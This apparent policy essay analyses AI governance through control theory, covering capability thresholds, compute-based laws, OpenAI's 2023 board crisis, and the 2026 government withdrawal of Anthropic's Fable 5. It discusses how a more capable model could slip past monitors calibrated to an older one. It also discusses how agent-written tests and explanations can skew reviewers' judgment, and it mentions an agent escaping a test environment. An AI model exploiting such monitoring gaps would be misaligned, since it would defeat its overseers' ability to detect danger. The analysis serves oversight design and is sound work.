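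Anthropic did not dispute the main finding. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. In a securities filing that month, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had probably already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

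METR criticized the August report more for false confidence than for a wrong number, because the available measurements could not distinguish 1.97 from 2.1. METR also used a different baseline from Anthropic's. It compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was higher than the average in METR's baseline period, a doubling by METR's measure would be less than a doubling by Anthropic's. With evidence this imprecise, the outcome depends largely on what a company's rule requires when the company can't tell whether a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule this out, and the word "expect" in Anthropic's policy allows a similar approach.

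The figures in the table also show how easily people can confuse the speed of researchers with the speed of progress. Cotra connects the two with a simple model in which progress comes from extra training compute and better methods. Suppose each has been contributing one unit of growth a year. If growth in compute doesn't speed up, better methods must contribute three units to double the total from two to four, so they must arrive three times as fast.

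Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. The estimate rises to roughly ten times after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak support because the staff figure came from informal emoji polls.

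In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had used public figures to estimate how much coding agents raised researchers' effective output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Even if Kwa is right, the result is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August, because by Cotra's arithmetic doubling labour speeds up progress by much less than a factor of two. A board that hears "twice as fast" therefore needs to ask whether this refers to labour or to progress.

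### When a new model replaces an old one

An accurate belief about an AI model can become wrong as soon as the company replaces the model. Carlucci and colleagues call this problem *model swap discontinuity*. They identified it with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for ways that ordinary variations in the work of people and machines can combine to create danger, even if nothing breaks. In their FRAM model of a developer, staff calibrate the monitoring system to the current AI model's behaviour. An upgrade changes that behaviour, but the monitoring stays the same.

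Suppose a monitor flags any session in which an agent tries several passwords, because the old model was an unskilled hacker. A more skilled model that needed only one attempt would not trigger an alert. The safety team would see fewer alerts after the upgrade and might conclude that the new model was safer.

The risk is greatest if staff get access to a model before the company has fully tested it or adjusted its monitors. Carlucci and colleagues derive a constraint that the company must detect the mismatch between the model's abilities and its safeguards, then either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to what the existing ones can handle. Limiting the model will usually be quicker, since new safeguards take time to build and test, but the company temporarily gives up some of the abilities it built the model for.

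A model's own work can also distort the beliefs of the people who check it. When a coding agent submits changes with an explanation, reviewers who read the explanation first tend to check whether the code does what the agent intended, and may not ask what else it does. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time. Over months, agents also write many of the tests and documents that reviewers use to decide what normal code looks like. If the agents consistently miss a certain kind of problem, the tests may miss it too.

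The researchers worked from public documents, so they could not confirm that any of this happens at a real company. However, the failures that led OpenAI to pause its model for long tasks in July 2026 make the model-swap problem at least plausible.

### Training compute as a legal stand-in for risk

Laws also reflect beliefs about AI. Legislators have to specify which models a law covers, but they can't test each one, so several laws set a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶.

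Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, two people who calculate it will get similar answers, and a model can't change the result by behaving well during a test. When legislators chose their compute thresholds, models trained with more compute were generally more capable. But a statute fixes that relationship as it stood at the time of drafting, like a process model that nobody updates.

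The relationship had already weakened by January 2025. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

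That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. DeepSeek then produced R1 by giving the model a comparatively small amount of further training, so R1 was also well below every threshold. Yet it was close to the frontier, matching OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of the time, on several tests of mathematics and programming.

Better training methods are one reason for this. Another is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computing. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close this gap by also covering models distilled from frontier models, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Users can also get better answers from the same model, without adding to the count of training operations, by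 letting it work on a problem for longer or by running many copies at once.

The European law has a better correction mechanism than California's. The European Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. A developer can also argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite being above the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature must make any changes.

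Because of these weaknesses, compute is better used as a first filter than as a measure of danger, and its defenders usually justify it as a filter. A compute threshold spares small developers from duties designed for large ones and helps regulators decide where to look first. It would be a mistake to infer that every model below the threshold is safe or that every model above it is dangerous, since an old, inefficient model can exceed the threshold and still be weaker than a newer model below it.

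### Overestimating the danger

A controller that overestimates a model's danger may also do harm. Like a regulator that rejects a good drug, it deprives people of something useful, and they may never know they lost out.

Companies sometimes overestimate their models' risks and capabilities on purpose. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Webull, an investment platform, reported that Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support the lower rating, but chose the more cautious one because of uncertainty. Anthropic also began to act as though its models could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons.

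The drawbacks of such caution depend on the safeguards it leads to. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured them for filters that block dangerous requests, chiefly about chemical weapons. The filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests, and required 23.7 percent more computing to run the model. These drawbacks are small if the model could help someone build a weapon, but if it couldn't, users put up with them for no benefit, and some of the people refused will be chemists and doctors with good reasons to ask.

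Overestimates can also damage the credibility of later warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller versions. The caution may have been sensible given what OpenAI knew, but critics cited the episode for years as an example of exaggerating the danger. An overcautious technical authority at NASA would have lost support in the same way.

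Underestimating a model's capabilities is usually worse than overestimating them when the potential harm is irreversible. A company can lift a needless restriction, but it can't recall a model whose weights have been stolen. This justifies leaning toward caution, but overly cautious decisions are harder to correct, because withholding a model produces little evidence that releasing it would have been safe, while harm from a released model is evidence against the decision to release it. A company that restricts a model out of uncertainty can reduce this problem by stating at the time which test results would lead it to lift the restriction.

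## Corporate boards as controllers, and the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

A board of directors is the controller directly above a company's executives. Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, so nearly everything they believe about the company comes from the people they oversee. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but four days later it agreed to take him back.

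Many of those involved have since testified in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury rejected the claims on 18 May 2026 because Musk had filed them too late, and did not rule on their merits. No court has therefore decided whose account of the crisis is more accurate.

### What a board can do

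Saylor Academy's *The Board of Directors*, a textbook chapter, divides a board's work into making decisions, monitoring the company and advising managers. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and major spending, and can demand information, but it leaves managers to run the company. According to the chapter, a board's most important decision is when to stop watching and intervene, and laws and bylaws give little guidance on this.

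These powers depend on what managers tell the board. A chief executive who reports problems openly gets better advice but gives the directors better grounds for dismissal. The chief executive therefore has a reason to hold back. In control terms, the chief executive is both the process the board controls and the board's main sensor. The market had a similar double role in the collapse of Bear Stearns.

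Boards also differ in how much power they have. Cullen and Brennan (2017), in *Differentiating control, monitoring and oversight*, rank these three roles by how much influence each implies. They interviewed 25 investment fund directors and held a focus group. A fund's board is legally responsible for the fund, but the firm that set up the fund and attracts its investors has most of the power. Cullen and Brennan found that this firm did the controlling and monitoring, leaving the board mainly with oversight.

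They extend the finding to other boards with legal responsibility but limited power, such as those of subsidiaries and state-owned bodies. The finding leaves open the possibility that some boards can do all three, but regulators and shareholders who assume that every board controls its company may be relying on a protection that doesn't exist. This warning may apply to OpenAI's Irish company, a subsidiary whose board oversees risk for EU purposes.

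### OpenAI's structure in 2023

The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman looked much stronger than a fund's board. It ran a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which governed all of OpenAI's activities, including the for-profit business it had created in 2019 to raise money. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

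Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the business but had no seat on the board.

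McCauley testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the nonprofit's mission. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony describes ordinary nonprofit practice.

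### How the crisis unfolded

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's announcements, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), and Sutskever's October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT without telling the board in advance |
| During 2023 | Several directors leave the board for various reasons; Sutskever no longer sees a majority that is friendly to Altman |
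| October 2023 | Toner publishes an article that criticises OpenAI; Sutskever and Altman discuss asking her to leave the board |
| Autumn 2023 | Sutskever sends the independent directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct |
| 16 November | Sutskever and the three independent directors sign the decision to dismiss Altman |
| 17 November | The board announces the dismissal and names Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive |
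| 18–19 November | Directors discuss a merger with Anthropic and negotiate over Altman's return; Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, replaces Murati |
| 20 November | Employees threaten to leave for Microsoft in a letter that more than 750 eventually sign; Sutskever is among them |
| 21 November | The board agrees to rehire Altman |
| March 2024 | The law firm WilmerHale completes a review of the events, and Altman rejoins the board |

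D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to stay on the board, as Fortune (2024) noted.

### What each controller knew and believed

The independent directors had doubted for some time that Altman was keeping them informed. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report Toner's testimony that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of notice. Zilis was a witness for Musk and had close ties to him, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

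The directors' most detailed evidence came from Sutskever. In a memo, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. She had heard one claim, about why Altman had left an earlier job, from another executive, and Sutskever did not check it with that executive. He suggested people the board might talk to, but did not recall the directors discussing whether to follow this up. He testified that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

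The directors had a reason to consult few people. Sutskever did not send Altman the memo because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Interviewing any member of staff could have alerted Altman, so the directors' distrust of their main source of information also made it risky to consult other sources. Sutskever also said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

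WilmerHale later reached similar conclusions about the process. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the board acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors believed the dismissal would ease the company's management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The board's process model included these beliefs about how OpenAI would react, and they were badly wrong.

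Altman disputes the board's account of his conduct. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider, and he said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. Piedmont Exedra reports that he attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He agreed to return only if the old board was replaced by a stable new one that "would work with me". This condition gave the person being controlled a say in choosing his controllers, though any chief executive might want the same after such a dispute.

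Murati's position was the hardest for the board to interpret. She testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But as interim chief executive she worked to bring him back, and she was the first to sign the employees' letter. Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and had not told her team that her own concerns had contributed to it. Murati said the board had not followed a process that people could trust, and that OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart.

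Murati's two positions are compatible, since a person can think a chief executive manages badly and still believe that a sudden dismissal will wreck the company. Sutskever described a similar change of mind. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report his testimony that he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. The board seems to have assumed that people who agreed about the problems with Altman's management would also support dismissing him.

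Employees knew much less than Murati did. In the board's announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Two days later the board added that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but again gave no details. Even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, threatened to resign unless it provided evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

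Many employees also had money at stake because OpenAI was preparing a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the company had collapsed, the sale would not have gone ahead. Sutskever testified that he was not worried at the time about losing his own equity. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports his estimate that it is now worth about $7 billion.

Not every employee signed for financial reasons. According to Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Nobody has established how many employees signed out of loyalty to Altman, out of financial interest, or for reasons like hers.

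Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning either. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying that a director should have contacted him beforehand, and he testified that he could not get clear answers afterwards. Microsoft's customers depended on OpenAI's models, and Nadella also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting or joining a rival. He offered to hire them both and, according to Field, every other OpenAI employee.

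This offer meant that employees who resigned in protest could leave together and continue the same work elsewhere instead of finding new jobs one by one, which made their threat to the board believable. Leveson and Thomas count the design of incentives as a form of control, and in that sense Microsoft had some control over OpenAI's staff without a seat on its board. Nadella had once said that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", referring to OpenAI, but he told the court that the remark was about technology.

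### Was safety the cause?

WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. Murati likewise said that her concerns were entirely about management.

The former directors' testimony makes it harder to separate trust from safety. According to Field, the alleged pattern of lies and omissions covered OpenAI's safety processes, as well as Altman's ownership of its startup fund and the release of ChatGPT. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing when the safety stakes were about to rise.

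The evidence about one such incident is weak. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Sutskever's memo covered the matter, relying on Murati's screenshots. But he testified that he did not know whether the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had opposed such a review. Assuming the allegation was true, Schizer said that a board could not tolerate this conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

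WilmerHale's reviewers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents, so their conclusion deserves weight. However, OpenAI, whose new board had hired the firm, published only a summary. Zilis complained that the firm did not tell the public what had really happened. The board's original statement said Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities, and the summary confirms that this statement accurately gave the board's reasons.

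Both accounts can be true if the board had no particular dangerous product in mind but no longer trusted what its chief executive told it, including about safety. In a control model, this is still a safety problem, because a board that cannot rely on its chief executive's reports would not know whether the next AI model had passed its review, even if every model so far had been harmless.

### Missing feedback or missing power

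One reading of the crisis is that the board lacked feedback. This explains why ChatGPT surprised the directors, why they needed a secret memo to learn about quarrels among executives, and why they misjudged the staff. It also suggests simple remedies, such as regular meetings between directors and senior staff without the chief executive.

But by November the directors had information from the memo, and they acted on it. They could have sought more by questioning the possible witnesses it named, which the board had the authority to do. They most needed feedback on how the company was likely to respond to a dismissal. Even a complete file on Altman's conduct would not have shown what 750 employees would do, but the directors could have got some of that feedback by asking Murati whether she would defend the decision in public.

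The other reading is that the board had formal authority without effective power. The directors did not control OpenAI's staff or Microsoft, which was both its investor and its computing supplier. They could remove Altman, but they could not stop employees from following him. On this reading, their position resembled that of the fund boards that Cullen and Brennan studied, which have legal responsibility while another party holds the power. This explains why a board with an undisputed right to dismiss its chief executive had to reverse the decision within days, which the feedback reading can't explain.

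That explanation is incomplete, because the board never lost its authority. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could in principle have refused to resign. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. He thought she could be right in extreme circumstances, but not in these. He also testified that the other directors were more open than he was to merging with Anthropic, an idea that quickly failed because of practical obstacles. The directors still had options, but with each they risked losing the organisation they were trying to govern.

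The second reading also treats power as fixed, although it depended partly on how the board acted. In their letter, employees complained about the process as well as the outcome. If the directors had secured Murati's public support, given Shear their evidence and called Nadella beforehand, fewer people might have threatened to leave. They didn't because Sutskever feared a leak, and Altman might have won anyway. Similarly, in simulations of NASA's technical authority, warrant holders who lost their credibility could no longer use their formal powers.

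The two explanations account for the crisis better together than separately. Poor feedback gave the board a false belief about its power, and it then used its largest control action without preparing the people whose cooperation it needed. The lack of power looks like the more serious fault. Better information might have persuaded the directors to wait or to build support, but it would not have enabled them to keep the staff if Altman and Microsoft opposed them.

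How an analyst classifies the failure depends on whether Altman misled the board about important matters, which remains in dispute. If he did, dismissing him was a justified control action that stopped too soon, but if he did not, the dismissal itself created the hazard by nearly breaking up the company. WilmerHale took a position between the two, finding that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

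### OpenAI's new board and the attorneys general

Nadella responded publicly to the crisis by saying that "surprises are bad". Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, reported that Microsoft would seek a larger role in OpenAI's governance. Nadella and Altman texted about possible new directors, and Musk's lawyers presented the texts as a sign of Microsoft's influence.

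In March 2024 OpenAI announced three more directors, stricter rules on conflicts of interest, new board committees and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline fixes part of the feedback fault, because a report can reach the board without passing through the chief executive. But Sutskever, as a director, could already speak to the rest of the board whenever he liked. He was not confident that he could do so safely, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made other employees less confident too.

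Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked the kind of safety experience their predecessors had. This matters because safety reports are of little use to directors who can't interpret them.

OpenAI then changed its structure. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a large stake, which was worth about $200 billion by the time of the trial. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had investigated the plan and allowed it to go ahead on conditions. Those that Delaware announced include the following:

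- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receive its information.
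- Within a year, at least one more of the foundation's directors must also be from outside the company's board.

The committee's power to halt a release is a useful addition because it is much less drastic than dismissing a chief executive. A board whose only strong action might destroy the company will hesitate to use it, and everyone else knows this. Few employees would resign over a delayed product. The chair's right to attend the company's meetings addresses a different fault by giving the committee information that does not depend on a summary from Altman.

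The two boards are still barely separate. At the time of the trial in May 2026, the foundation had eight directors. All but the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so seven of them were overseeing decisions they had helped to make. Altman was chief executive of both organisations. When asked in court whether he could fire himself, he eventually said he had "no present intent of doing so".

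The attorneys general are a controller that the old board did not have. In 2023 nobody outside OpenAI had a clear role in supporting the directors, but now a state official can object if the company ignores the conditions it accepted. However, attorneys general enforce legal commitments and do not test models, so they could ask whether the committee received the information it was due but would have trouble judging whether it was right to approve a model's release. The conditions also do not affect the employees' ability to leave, which decided the outcome in 2023.

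### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic chose a different design, which it announced two months before OpenAI's crisis. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors. They have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The share of the board they could elect was to grow in stages to a majority. They also receive advance notice of some decisions that could significantly change the company.

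The trust mainly improves directors' incentives. Directors who owe their seats to investors or to the chief executive may be reluctant to challenge them, and a director elected by the trust has less reason to be. The trust also separates choosing directors from serving on the board, so a chief executive who wanted a friendlier board would have to persuade people outside it. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors filled vacancies themselves, and a few departures were enough to change the board's balance.

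However, the trustees are further from the company's daily work than a board is. Their main control action is to replace directors, and the new directors would then have to change the executives' decisions, so the trust is poorly suited to stopping a particular release. The trustees also depend largely on Anthropic and the directors for information. If they discovered a problem only after the board had missed it, they would probably be too late to do much about it.

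Under the design Anthropic described in 2023, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. A badly designed trust with unlimited powers would be dangerous, but under this provision the trust stays independent only as long as enough shareholders tolerate it.

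As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic discussed its threshold for AI-accelerated research in securities filings, which are another source of feedback. US law can make directors personally liable for a serious misstatement in such a filing unless they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to check what executives tell them. But the law protects people who buy shares, so it covers a danger to the public only if that danger also matters to investors.

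Neither the trust nor the filings would have much effect on a threatened walkout like the one at OpenAI. If directors elected by the trust dismissed a popular chief executive, Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, and a rival could offer to hire them. The trustees could keep the directors in their seats, whereas OpenAI had no outside body that could do this, but they could not make employees stay. Before announcing the dismissal, the board would need to explain its reasons to senior staff and arrange for someone they trusted to take over.

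## When several authorities control the same developer

A frontier developer and its board answer to federal agencies, US states and, if the developer sells in Europe, the European Union. Even if each authority does its own job properly, a danger might remain uncontrolled, because some faults arise only between controllers. STAMP includes two such faults.

In an *overlap*, two controllers act on the same process and may give conflicting orders. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen, Germany. An air traffic controller told one crew to descend, while the collision-avoidance device in their cockpit told them to climb. That crew obeyed the controller. The other aircraft's device had also told its pilots to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. An overlap can also fail if each controller relies on the other to act, as could happen with the shared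 duty to monitor drugs in the Vioxx case.

In a *boundary gap*, each controller regards a problem as outside its responsibility, so neither acts. Leveson's example is a steelworks where a signal that showed transport workers the state of a blast furnace stopped working, and the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. She also cites a suggestion that such faults become more likely as more levels of management separate two departments from their nearest common manager. Federal agencies share the president as a common manager. Only Congress and the courts can settle differences between California and the federal government, and nobody has that role between the US and the EU.

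### Who can order what

These are the main authorities over a US developer in late 2026:

| Authority | Control actions | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Requires licences for exports, immediately if it sends the company a letter | Remote use of a model may not legally be an export |
| Commerce's AI testing centre | Tests models and safeguards | Cannot delay a release |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models the federal framework covers | Developers take part voluntarily |
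| Pentagon | Stops buying from a developer; labels it a supply-chain risk | Affects mainly government work |
| Antitrust agencies, and private plaintiffs through the courts | Challenge agreements among competitors | Do not assess AI safety |
| California | Fines developers that break SB 53 | Cannot require approval before a release |
| New York | Fines developers that break the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Cannot require approval before a release |
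| EU AI Office | Demands documents and access to models; restricts or withdraws a model; fines | Covers only models on the EU market |
| National authorities in the EU | Supervise many products built on AI models | Mostly leave the underlying model to the AI Office |
| China's Commerce Ministry | Licenses exports of listed Chinese technologies | Affects a US developer mainly if it wants Chinese technology |

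Apart from the courts, only the Commerce Department and the EU's AI Office can take a released model away from its users. Their demands could conflict. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it. In June, Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny two models to every foreign national, anywhere in the world. If Commerce repeated that order now, Anthropic would need a US licence to give European evaluators access.

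Governments also define exports differently. In October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but it does not cover foreigners using the model through a website or app. The US Commerce Department had treated that kind of use as an export in June.

Authority can also be split within one country. Germany is planning an AI safety institute whose scope is still unsettled, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. The institute's core work is to cover both "security", the field of the federal information security office, and "safety", the field of the network regulator. An AI agent that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's servers would concern both fields.

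### A voluntary framework with several designers

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to coordinate federal policy on cyber threats. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) describes how little the office coordinated in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for an executive order, reportedly because he thought the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. The president then withdrew the draft order hours before the signing ceremony without warning Bessent or Cairncross.

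Staff cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had made it harder for companies to know whom to tell about threats, according to an industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). This is a boundary gap in feedback, because a company may be willing to report a danger but find nobody responsible for receiving the report.

On 2 June, the president signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of the models' hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design this framework, in consultation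 with Commerce and several White House offices. The order does not name anyone to settle disagreements among the three. It also states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for cyber defence. Three days later, with the voluntary framework still unfinished, Commerce ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The federal decisions over the next four weeks had different legal bases.

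| Decision | Controller | Authority | Main information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June: suspend foreign access to both Anthropic models | Commerce | Export regulations | A report from Amazon of a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 26 June: allow Mythos 5 for about 100 US organisations | Commerce | Export regulations | Two weeks of talks and joint review |
| 26 June: limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners | White House and Commerce officials | A request | OpenAI's previews of the model |
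| 30 June: lift the controls on both Anthropic models | Commerce | Export regulations | The joint review and a new safeguard |
| 7 July: clear GPT-5.6 for wide release | Trump administration | No formal licence | Government tests and meetings with OpenAI |

The two sides disagree about the first decision, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says that a trusted partner demonstrated a serious way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputes this. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, the company says it got a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and that officials never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

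Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence the company received from the government as verbal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested the technique on other models. Several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its results address whether the technique gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, which is the question Commerce needed to answer.

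The original report came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing and competes with it. A regulator should still want to hear from a company with these interests, because it may notice flaws that others miss, but the regulator also needs a second source. The Commerce Department had one in its own testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that the centre eventually tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre's researchers already thought so on 12 June, the department had evidence against its own order.

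The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It would not have stopped a US citizen from using the technique to attack a company, but it would have barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using the model to work on a repair. It would also have shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. Anthropic's eventual fix was much narrower, a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often.

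Commerce's legal authority was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But the release rule excludes a program's machine-readable version, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Treasury's sanctions powers would have been an even weaker basis because they exempt "informational materials".

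The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the letter the preclearance regime that the June order had disclaimed. This is too strong as a legal claim, because the disclaimer covers only the section that creates the voluntary framework, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. But the order and the letter did conflict in practice. A developer that read the order on 2 June would reasonably have believed it could release a model without permission, and ten days later it could no longer safely rely on that belief.

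Other federal decisions conflicted too. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet federal agencies were among the organisations cleared to use Mythos 5 in June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The administration was also promoting exports of American AI, but a technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would hesitate to buy models that the US government might switch off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

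It was unclear whose agreement Anthropic needed. On 29 June, Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that Commerce had cleared Mythos 5 but that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved Fable 5. Commerce, which had imposed the licence requirement, lifted it on 30 June.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned release. It expected to stagger the launch, but not to the extent officials requested. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had to approve each customer, and there were only about 20 at first. OpenAI complied but objected to the process becoming the long-term default.

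OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but its main rival, Anthropic, had just lost two models after reportedly refusing a request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic now implicitly threaten every developer. This is plausible, although OpenAI was already cooperating before 12 June, so the threat may not explain everything it agreed to.

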